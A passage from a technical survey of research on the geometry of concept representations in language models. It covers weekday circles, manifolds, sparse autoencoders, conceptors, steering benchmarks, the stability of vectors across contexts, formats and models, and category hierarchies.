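Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, based on the cosines between their directions. Days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, and their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two indices combined. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The radius varied with how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and don't know why. There may be few such features, or most may have more than two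 dimensions.

### The model reads the circle but doesn't rotate it

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, close to what guessing would produce, although it also has the circles.

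They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions where no weekday lies, including some inside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Positions between days also have meaning, since "very early" on a day lies slightly towards the day before.

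So later layers read the day from the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B then gets the answer by ordinary addition, rather than by rotating the circle as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

They showed this by transplanting part of an activation between prompts at layer 18. When they transplanted it from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February". Transplanting it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model produce 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, 63% of these transplants produced the correct sum, so the error often came from converting the sum back to a month.

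Llama represents the sums on circles with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than on a circle of months, which would have period 12. On a circle with period T, the number n is at (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)). The numbers 4 and 14 therefore share a position on the circle with period 10, but circles with longer periods separate them. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on month arithmetic sharpened the decimal circles but not the others.

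The two sets of results are compatible because Engels and colleagues intervened where the model reads the name of the day, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model computes the answer. A circular arrangement can be real, and the model can depend on it, even if we can't tell from the circle how the model calculates.

### Representation manifolds

Colours, dates and ages also have values that vary gradually. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe such a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. They assume that the model maps values to directions continuously and one to one. Under this assumption, the representation has the same basic shape as the concept. A cycle of dates becomes a closed loop and a range of years becomes an open curve, though either may bend through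 many dimensions.

Their second assumption links cosines to distances. For two nearby values z and z′ at distance d, the cosine between their representations is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. They prove that lengths measured along the curve are then proportional to lengths in the concept:

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) · length in the concept

On the weekday circle, the cosine at a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so g′(0) is −1/2 and the factor is 1. The path along the circle from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the path from Monday to Tuesday, which matches the number of days. The straight line from Monday to Thursday is only about 2.2 times as long as the line from Monday to Tuesday, because it cuts across the circle. Straight-line distances and cosines between concept vectors can therefore be misleading for values that are far apart.

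In GPT-2 small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they weren't evenly spaced, as recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit, with a correlation of 0.99, by measuring distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. They tried this scale after the plain one had failed, so the result would be more convincing if the stretched part of the curve moved in a model released in another year.

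Placing a concept's values along a curve lets later layers extract more information with a single dot product. If the years lay on a straight line, a dot product and a threshold could separate early years from late ones but couldn't pick out the 1940s. On an arc, the same operation can isolate any decade. This may be why even the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B weave up and down in a third dimension.

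### How SAEs divide a manifold

An SAE can only describe a curve using straight directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same latents describe every point on it. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold, such as one latent for each weekday. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active, and no small group describes the whole manifold.

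Five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone who inspected these latents one at a time could conclude that the model has only narrow features for digits and decades, although the latents together trace one continuous curve. Moving activations along such curves, for example from the average activation for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

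It is also hard to tell which latents belong together. Clustering them by the cosines between their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not recover the right groups in a test on colours, days and temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents are active together. They also used it to find a manifold they hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

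Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that many-dimensional features can cause feature splitting. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and size t, and an SAE may use at most k latents for it at a time, with k less than d. To keep the error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active latent, the number is inversely proportional to the error. An error below 10% of the radius takes 16 evenly spaced directions, even if strengths can be negative, and halving the error takes about twice as many. If two can be active together, two perpendicular directions reproduce the circle exactly.

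Their alternative replaces single latents with groups that each span a subspace. The training objective limits how many groups are active but lets several coordinates vary within each. In Mistral 7B, one group represented all twelve months as a ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, the method reduced feature absorption compared with ordinary SAEs of matched size, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

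### A Gaussian distribution over concept vectors

Other methods add dimensions to concepts that have no obvious order. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, represent a concept by a distribution of vectors. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 examples and 5,000 counterexamples. They repeatedly drew 1,000 of each and trained a linear classifier on them, which gave 1,000 vectors w per concept. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution,

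w ~ N(μ, Σ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is a diagonal matrix with the variance of each coordinate. The trained vectors for a concept mostly had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other.

This spread mainly describes uncertainty about one vector, because all the vectors for "bird" came from the same pool of texts and differed in which texts were randomly drawn. It does not show that the concept has many dimensions. If the errors are nearly perpendicular, cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 mean that the error's squared length is 11% to 25% of the true vector's. The method also couldn't represent the weekday circle, because a Gaussian is densest at its centre, where there are no days.

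The steering results don't favour the distribution over a single vector either. When Llama-2-7B was steered from angry film reviews to joyful ones, vectors sampled near the centre of the distribution scored 2.98 for joyfulness, the vector from a single classifier trained on all the data scored 3.02, and the difference in means scored only 1.80. Zhao and colleagues found the text somewhat more coherent with their sampled vectors, but they steered with the average of those vectors, which is itself a single vector close to the distribution's mean, μ.

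### Conceptors

A conceptor keeps many directions but gives each a different weight. The method comes from work on recurrent networks in 2014. Subtract a reference point, such as the mean, from each activation and let R be the matrix of average products between coordinates, which is then the covariance matrix. The conceptor is

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ > 0 sets how much variance a direction needs to survive. Along a direction with variance r, it multiplies the activation by r/(r + λ). With λ = 1, directions with variances of 9, 1 and 0.1 keep 90%, 50% and 9% of their values.

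*A conceptor by any other name* uses vectors for 275 roles, such as "pirate" and "accountant", to explain the advantage of a conceptor over a hard cutoff. After centring, these vectors span 274 dimensions, and much of that space is noise. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance removes most of the noise, but it keeps the tenth direction in full and discards the eleventh entirely. A conceptor instead reduces the influence of directions gradually as their variance decreases.

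A conceptor can, however, keep directions that vary greatly but aren't part of the concept. If texts about grief vary greatly in formality, it will keep formality. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* that the extra directions may reflect topic or wording. They fitted conceptors to sentiment, political views and expressions of depression in five models. For sentiment, 20 directions kept about half of the squared length of new activations, compared with about a quarter for the difference in means. Using more of a conceptor's directions never lowers this share, so the result alone is weak evidence about the concept. A control using neutral texts on the same topics is more informative. For sentiment and political leaning, the conceptors' directions preserved the contrast better than directions fitted to the neutral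 texts.

When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used conceptors to steer what the models wrote, the extra directions brought no benefit. A judge rated the steered answer as expressing the target more strongly in 47.1% of comparisons when steering used the full conceptor, and in 50.1% when it used only the conceptor's leading direction. The rate was 13.4% for adding the difference in means and 74.4% for prompting. The conceptor's advantage over the difference in means therefore came from which direction it used and how it applied it, not from the number of directions. The researchers write that reconstructing activations may take more directions than influencing behaviour.

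### MAxBench

Animals and countries have many values but no natural order. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compare ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method produces a geometric object, such as a line or a subspace. They draw random points from it, and for each point s they change the model's activation h to

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

where α sets the strength. A good representation of animals should make the model mention only animals, but many different ones. They score the answers from 0 to 2 as in AxBench, but add a fourth rating to the harmonic mean, for diversity, which depends on how evenly the answers spread over different animals and kinds of animal. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-1B:

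| Source of the points | Concept | Fluency | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one direction | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Several SAE latents | 0.63 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Random directions around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Subspace of differences between values, around the mean | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Prompting | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

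The subspace clearly outperforms the single direction, but the number of dimensions explains only part of the gap. The single direction's diversity score is only slightly lower, and it should have been much lower if a lack of dimensions were the main problem. Performance also changed little as the subspaces grew from 1 to 16 dimensions. The offset, which is the point around which a method draws its samples, mattered more. In all four models, the same subspaces did better when centred on the concept's mean than when centred on the origin. Random directions around the mean did fairly well in Gemma-3-1B but much worse in the other models, so the choice of directions matters too.

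The offset may help partly because it keeps the activation normal. In the three-dimensional example, the mean of the grief texts is (3, 2, 1), while the difference in means is (3, 1, 0), because subtraction removes the last coordinate, which all texts share. Blending an activation with the difference vector reduces that shared coordinate, while blending it with the mean preserves it. The low fluency of text produced with the single direction fits this explanation. Ordinary steering adds the vector, which leaves the shared coordinate unchanged, but Appapogu and colleagues found that it often made the model repeat a few examples.

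They also fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages for the seven days of the week. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting, 1.84 for the best subspace and 1.33 for the difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored 1.71 and the best subspace 1.81. Knowing the right shape therefore helps in some models, but a flat subspace often comes close. No method consistently beat prompting.

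### Where a single vector is enough

A concept with many values may still have a usable direction for each value, as the weekdays do. A researcher who only wants to detect mentions of Monday loses little by using a single vector.

Many other concepts are matters of yes or no, or of degree. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes sentiment, political perspective and refusal among its linear findings. The exceptions in language models mostly involve cycles, such as days and months, or numbers, as in addition and the periodic table, which both form spirals. These exceptions give little reason to expect that honesty lies on a ring, although researchers may have looked for curves mainly where they expected them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied three concepts, and in 25 of 30 comparisons, features based on the difference in means predicted the label better than 20 conceptor directions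 did.

### Distinguishing dimensions from noise

Sampling noise shrinks as the number of texts grows. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that when the concept examples are fixed and N comparison examples are drawn at random, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N. Their experiments on images, text and tables are consistent with this. The result holds for the difference in means and for several classifiers, and *α-TCAV* (2026) reports that it seems to hold quite generally.

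A concept can have several dimensions even if its vector converges as N grows. For example, the average of many weekday texts converges on the centre of the circle that the weekdays form, so it doesn't reveal the circle. A better test is to compute a separate vector for each value or kind of text and check whether the differences between these vectors persist as each group grows, since differences caused by noise shrink towards zero.

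The pattern of the differences also helps distinguish a circle from noise. If seven noisy estimates of the same vector have equally long, mutually perpendicular errors, every pair has a cosine of −1/6, or about −0.17, after centring. Seven days evenly spaced on a circle have the same average cosine, but the individual cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 for days that are one, two and three days apart. Seven items can sit around a circle in 360 different orders, if direction and starting point don't matter, so a random order would match the calendar only once in 360 times. A match is weaker evidence if a researcher has searched many planes for a ring.

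Persistent differences between vectors for the same concept can still come from a separate feature, such as topic or formality. Suppose texts about losing a parent and texts about losing a pet give reliably different grief vectors. One could hold the overall grief score fixed, move the activation from the parent group towards the pet group, and see whether the model starts writing about pets. If it does, the model uses the second dimension, which separates the two groups. Grief would still be reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition if its intensity and the kind of loss varied independently, and one vector for each would then be enough.

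## Stability tests: whether a concept keeps its vector across contexts, formats and models

Researchers compute a concept vector from particular texts, in a particular format, inside one model. If changing the format changes a concept's vector, the vector also encodes the format. Suppose two formats give the vectors c + a and c + b, where c comes from the concept and a and b from the formats. If all three parts are perpendicular to each other and a and b are equally long, the cosine between the two vectors equals the concept's share of each vector's squared length, so a cosine of 0.8 would mean that the concept accounts for 80%. The format parts then lower the cosine just as sampling errors do, but they do not shrink as researchers add texts.

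Vectors can also change while their relations to each other stay the same. Suppose a model represents joy as (1, 0) and calm as (0.8, 0.6) in one context, and as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in another. Both vectors have rotated by 90 degrees, so a joy vector from the first context is useless in the second, but the cosine between joy and calm is still 0.8. We therefore need separate tests for whether directions stay the same and whether the relations among them do. Braun calls the stability of a direction "universality" and treats it as a stronger property than linearity in a single context.

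### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Feature Stories*, vectors changed little when the researchers left out a language or genre, but all the texts were stories. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, changed the format more drastically. They studied relations such as "antonym", which a prompt can express through open-ended examples ("hot → cold") or multiple-choice questions. If x is such a prompt and t changes its language or format but not its relation, an invariant representation f satisfies

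f(t(x)) = f(x)

They first tested function vectors, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find one, researchers insert each attention head's output into a prompt with scrambled examples and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. The function vector is the sum of the most effective heads' outputs.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for invariant heads directly. They computed the cosine between each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. They also made a table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of format. They scored each head by the rank correlation between its cosines and this table. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector, although they don't compute it as a difference in means. In Llama 3.1, these vectors had an average cosine of 0.8 between languages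 and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

A larger study, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), tests seven relations in three formats on four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations. For concept vectors, the average was 0.55, so they also retain some information about the format.

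It is unsurprising that the concept vectors were more invariant, since the researchers chose their heads for exactly that. The steering tests are more informative. The prompts mixed English antonyms with translations into French and ended with a word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, after adding an antonym vector from each format:

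| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" (start of a French antonym), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vector mainly encodes the relation, unlike the function vector, which encodes the language and format of its source. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely in Spanish prompts, so they don't just promote English words.

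But the invariant heads don't seem to be the ones that make the model perform the task. The top five heads of each kind didn't overlap in any of the four models. In the 2025 study, adding a function vector to a prompt without examples made Llama 3.1 70B perform the task 58% of the time, compared with 2% for a concept vector. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the invariant heads may detect the relation while other heads carry it out, or that the invariant heads may be a backup. Either way, a model can have a stable vector for a concept but rely mostly on less stable ones.

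### Two relations without a stable vector

The 2025 study found no invariant representation of "previous" or "next". Some of its prompts asked for the neighbour of a day, month, letter or number, and others asked for the item just before or after an asterisk in a row of letters or words. No head scored above 0.16 for these two concepts, while the best score for antonyms, categories and translation was 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly, and 62% of those with an asterisk.

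This failure may occur because the model uses different methods for different tasks, since recalling that Tuesday follows Monday has little in common with reading the letter beside an asterisk. The model could also represent "next" in a non-linear form that the score misses, as Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge. Adding one constant vector can't move every weekday to the next, but that doesn't explain the failure, because a "next" vector could instead trigger later layers to find the next item.

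The model's behaviour gives some support to the view that it lacks a general concept of "next". On puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with a heavily shuffled one, even though the prompt showed the new order. The 2026 study didn't include these two relations.

### How context moves a concept

Even a single word has no fixed position in activation space. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word appears. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w", and into five others that emphasise something specific, such as the feelings that w evokes. The displacement of a word is

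displacement = activation in the specific prompt − activation in the neutral prompt

Hu and colleagues conclude that the specific prompt moves each concept in its own direction and that no single vector captures the changes. If the prompt added the same vector to every word, all the displacements would be equal. Across 23 models from six families, the main axis of variation among the displacements explained only 7–15% of their variance.

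Their other measurements suggest a less extreme picture. The average squared angle between a word's displacement and the mean direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to an angle of about 38 to 50 degrees, or a cosine of 0.79 to 0.65. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated displacements would be at nearly 90 degrees to any given direction. So the prompt pushes most words in a similar direction, but each word also has a large movement of its own.

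Each word's individual movement depends partly on its meaning. Abstract words deviated more from the mean direction than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that a concept like grief is more sensitive to context than one like hammer.

Concepts that move in similar directions in one model also do so, to some extent, in other models, even though the displacement vectors themselves are not comparable between models. For each held-out word, Hu and colleagues found the other words that had moved in similar directions in Qwen2.5-7B, then used those words' displacements in another model to predict the held-out word's displacement there. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities.

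### When context changes the relations

Context can also change the relations among concepts. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that a scrambled order of the days of the week was the only valid one. They compared the distances between the days' average activations at the end of the prompt with the distances on two circles, one for each order. In Gemma-31B, the activation distances had a correlation of 0.87 with distances on the scrambled circle and −0.03 with distances on the normal one. When they declared a hierarchy of the days instead, the activations were arranged by each day's depth in the tree.

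The model also used the new arrangement. Replacing one day's activation with another's made it name the day that followed the replacement day in the scrambled order. Smaller models mostly didn't reorganise the days this clearly, and Qwen-9B kept them in the normal circle.

In Gemma-31B, the normal order was still present at the token for the day, and the scrambled order replaced it only by the end of the sentence. This is consistent with the experiments in which models read a weekday from its usual circle in early layers. A claim that the relations among concepts are stable therefore has to specify the token position as well as the model and layer.

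### A truth direction during a conversation

A fixed direction can also give the same answers opposite scores when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones. Scores along a direction for ethics flipped in the same way.

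The classifier might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day prompts included, so that it had to work with and without them. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious, and another in which it promotes chakras and calls itself a god. The classifier labelled answers to general science questions correctly throughout, but its labels for answers about the topic of the conversation flipped.

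The model's answers changed to match. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In a scripted debate between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

Since the direction still worked for general questions, it probably had not moved. More simply, it may represent what is true according to the role the model is playing, which agrees with the facts in most texts. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-based explanation. If so, the vector is stable but was mislabelled as "truth", and a lie detector based on it would fail in the conversations where people need it most. The same steering intervention could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

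The evidence comes from a few conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

### Before and after further training

Further training changes a model, so a vector extracted beforehand may no longer represent the concept. Some researchers extract a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual recall questions once, then use it to guide reinforcement learning, which assumes that the direction does not change during training. Nabi (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, using 200 texts of each kind to compare Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly released version that had undergone reinforcement learning on school mathematics.

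The difference-in-means vectors from the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.453. The similarity was high in the first layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15 of 28. The two kinds of text were still perfectly separable at the best layer, with an AUROC of 1.00 before and after.

The second AUROC was measured with a direction recomputed in the trained model, so it doesn't show that the old direction still works. The old direction might still work, since its cosine with the new one is higher than the 0.03 or so typical of two random directions in this 1,024-dimensional space. But steering with the old vector would mostly add something other than the new direction.

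Some of the rotation may have little to do with reasoning. Word statistics alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99, so many different directions can separate them. Even within one model, the difference in means and a linear probe had an average cosine of only 0.85. Nabi also used a checkpoint that someone else had trained, so other differences between the models could contribute to the rotation. The experiment is good evidence that detection can stay near-perfect when the direction changes a lot, but weaker evidence about how a model represents reasoning.

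### The current character and the previous one

A model can store the same fact in two forms within a single text. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying one of 15 traits such as bravery or patience. At each full stop, they tried to read the traits of all the characters described so far. Their probe contained four linear classifiers and learned which one to use for each character at each position.

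One classifier specialised in the character under discussion and another in the one discussed just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob hold "cool" in the current-entity slot and "tall" in the prior-entity slot.

The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is brave" is almost unrelated to the one for "the previous character was brave". If the previous-character slot were a rotated copy of the current-character slot, traits with similar directions in one would also have similar directions in the other. But the similarities between traits in one slot correlated at only 0.34 with those in the other, which suggests that the two slots also relate the traits to each other differently. However, Bogdan and Lindsey deliberately chose traits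 with distinct meanings, so there may have been few real similarities to preserve, and noise would then lower the correlation.

The model also uses the slots for different questions. The researchers transplanted activations between prompts to see which ones changed the model's answers. To answer "Who came after Alice?", the model used the prior-entity slot. To answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", it used only the current-entity slot, even though a probe could read the answer from either one. When asked whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits, it combined the two slots.

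A vector for grief computed from texts about a grieving person would therefore probably match the current-entity form. It could give a low score at a later sentence about the priest, even though the model still represents the widow mentioned before him as grieving. This storage scheme also partly answers the objection that a sum of concept vectors can't show who has which property. It has limits, though. Most models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested had trouble with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which attach two relations to one word, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them well.

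### Between text and images

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested whether a concept's vector from text also represents that concept in images. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both text and images. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image's activation pointed in the same direction as the vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the resulting image showed.

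When told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities at layer 1, and about 70% of the seasons, where guessing among the four would give 25%. Without this hint, it reliably recognised only animals. The test failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer. A failure may only mean that the search for an image didn't succeed, so these figures are a lower limit on the alignment.

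Earlier work had found such alignment only in the middle and late layers. However, a model has combined little information across tokens by layer 1, so the vector there is probably close to a representation of the word itself. The result is good evidence that pictures and words share representations in early layers, but weaker evidence about broad concepts that no single word expresses. The success rate collapsed in Gemma's middle layers but not in InternVL 3 8B, which the researchers tested only on animals.

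Transfer can also fail between two kinds of image. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) computed the step from two to three in 46 vision models, separately for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. It did the same for nine other contrasts, such as clean and dirty. Within one kind of image, the steps agreed in direction more than chance would predict in 99.1% of tests. Between two kinds, they did so in 52.2% of all tests and 46.9% of those for two and three.

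The step from dog to horse transferred in 99.3% of tests, and the step from young to old in 94.6%. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that these concepts look similar in every format. A horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but three fingers don't look like the digit 3.

Models trained to match images with captions did better. For the numbers two and three, a CLIP model passed the test for every pair of image types, while a model trained only to classify images failed for eight of the twelve pairs. Captions may help because they use the word "three" for both fingers and digits. But the test is lenient, and the CLIP model passed even though most of its vector for "one more" is specific to the type of image. Its steps had average cosines of 0.51 to 0.74 with the direction from the same type of image, and only 0.08 to 0.29 with directions from other types.

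### Between models

Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and use them differently. Researchers can instead calculate the cosines between concept vectors within each model, then compare those cosines across models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) finds nearly the same arrangement of 21 emotions in five models. Scherbakov and colleagues compared all 536,130 cosines between their concept vectors across three models. They consider the agreement close enough for one model to stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbours.

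*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes a separate truth direction for each category of statement and compares how these directions are arranged across models. Agreement averaged 0.861 between models of the same family and 0.786 between families. Agreement was close to zero in an early layer, so the models must build this arrangement rather than take it from their input vectors.

Another approach is to align the two spaces first. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses a rigid alignment, which can't stretch the space. It then compares the positions of concepts and the steps between them:

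| Models compared | Similarity of positions | Similarity of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Two models can place a pair of concepts at different positions and still have the same difference between them. If grief and joy are at (3, 2) and (1, 2) in one model and at (3, −4) and (1, −4) in another, the two positions for grief have a cosine of only 0.06, but the difference between grief and joy is (2, 0) in both. This favours computing concept vectors as differences between concepts, which cancels whatever a model adds to every activation.

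A linear map fitted on ordinary text can carry vectors from model A to model B by predicting B's activations from A's, so that h_B ≈ M·h_A + b. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) shows that steering vectors and probes must then be transferred differently. A steering vector δ is a difference between activations, so b cancels and δ becomes M·δ. A probe w turns an activation into a score. If N maps B's activations back to A's, that score is w·(N·h_B) plus a constant, so the probe becomes Nᵀ·w. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses linear maps between models to steer large models with vectors from small ones.

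A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so successful transfer shows that the two models' directions correspond, but not that the concepts have the same cosines in both. Rotations preserve cosines, so requiring the map to be a rotation is a stricter test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the vocabulary directions of language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a direction by its relation to a fixed set of anchor texts, then reconstructs it in a new model from that model's activations on the same texts, without fitting a map on the concept.

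The reason models share a geometry is less clear. Language models learn from similar text, and word co-occurrence alone can produce an orderly geometry. Hu and colleagues found that language models agreed more with each other than with older word vectors based on co-occurrence, and that scrambling the prompts reduced the agreement. But those word vectors are the same in every context, so they could not have reproduced an effect of context. Comparing models trained on different kinds of text would be a better test. Agreement between models also doesn't show whether they have a single grief direction or a bundle of features for funerals, widows and ashes, since two models with the same bundle would agree just as well.

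## Tests against exact structure: mathematical concepts and category hierarchies

Some relations between concepts are known exactly. Every owl is a bird, and in algebra every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. If a model's concept vectors preserve such relations, researchers should be able to recover them from the vectors alone. Researchers can't check a grief vector this way, because nobody can say exactly how grief relates to sorrow or regret.

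### Categories of words

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" to categories such as "animal". Adding an animal vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, since otherwise it would be partly a mammal vector. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and all other words a dot product of zero. From this they prove that a category's vector is perpendicular to its difference from a subcategory's vector:

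v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a vector at a right angle to it. For example, if animal is (2, 0, 0), mammal could be (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1).

The theorem assumes that such vectors exist, so Park and colleagues looked for them in Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet. They first whitened the token vectors, transforming them so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Vectors computed from 70% of a category's words also picked out the other 30%. Adding the step from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. The cosine between a category's vector and the difference in the formula was close to zero, as predicted.

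### How much of the geometry is automatic

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this result is trivial. Whitening tends to make the vectors of different words perpendicular, and does so exactly if there are at least as many dimensions as words. Any made-up hierarchy then passes the test. For example, if three words have vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a nonsense category containing all three has the mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The vector for a subcategory containing only the first word differs from this mean by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of the mean and this difference is zero, so the two are perpendicular.

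The argument holds only approximately for Gemma because it has far more words than dimensions. But the same pattern appeared for categories of random objects and even for untrained token vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

In the first of their two controls, Park and colleagues replaced the parent category with a random one, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71, whatever the two stand for.

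The second control is more informative. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so the two vectors share much of their data. To reduce this overlap, Park and colleagues drew 70% of the words separately for each category. With shuffled token vectors, the cosine fell to about −0.2. This is roughly the value expected if all words were perpendicular, which would be −0.24 for a category twice as large as its subcategory and −0.19 for one three times as large. With the real token vectors, the cosine stayed near zero, so the words in one sample must resemble those left out of it. The result is therefore not entirely trivial, but it may show little more than that words in a category have something in common.

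Word co-occurrence is enough to produce this geometry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the 70% test to artificial word vectors that depend only on the distances between words in WordNet. The cosines were again close to zero. Distance is symmetric, so it can't show which of two categories includes the other. In this method, that information comes from the word lists, because the researchers put every mammal word on the animal list but not every animal word on the mammal list.

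### A lattice of concepts

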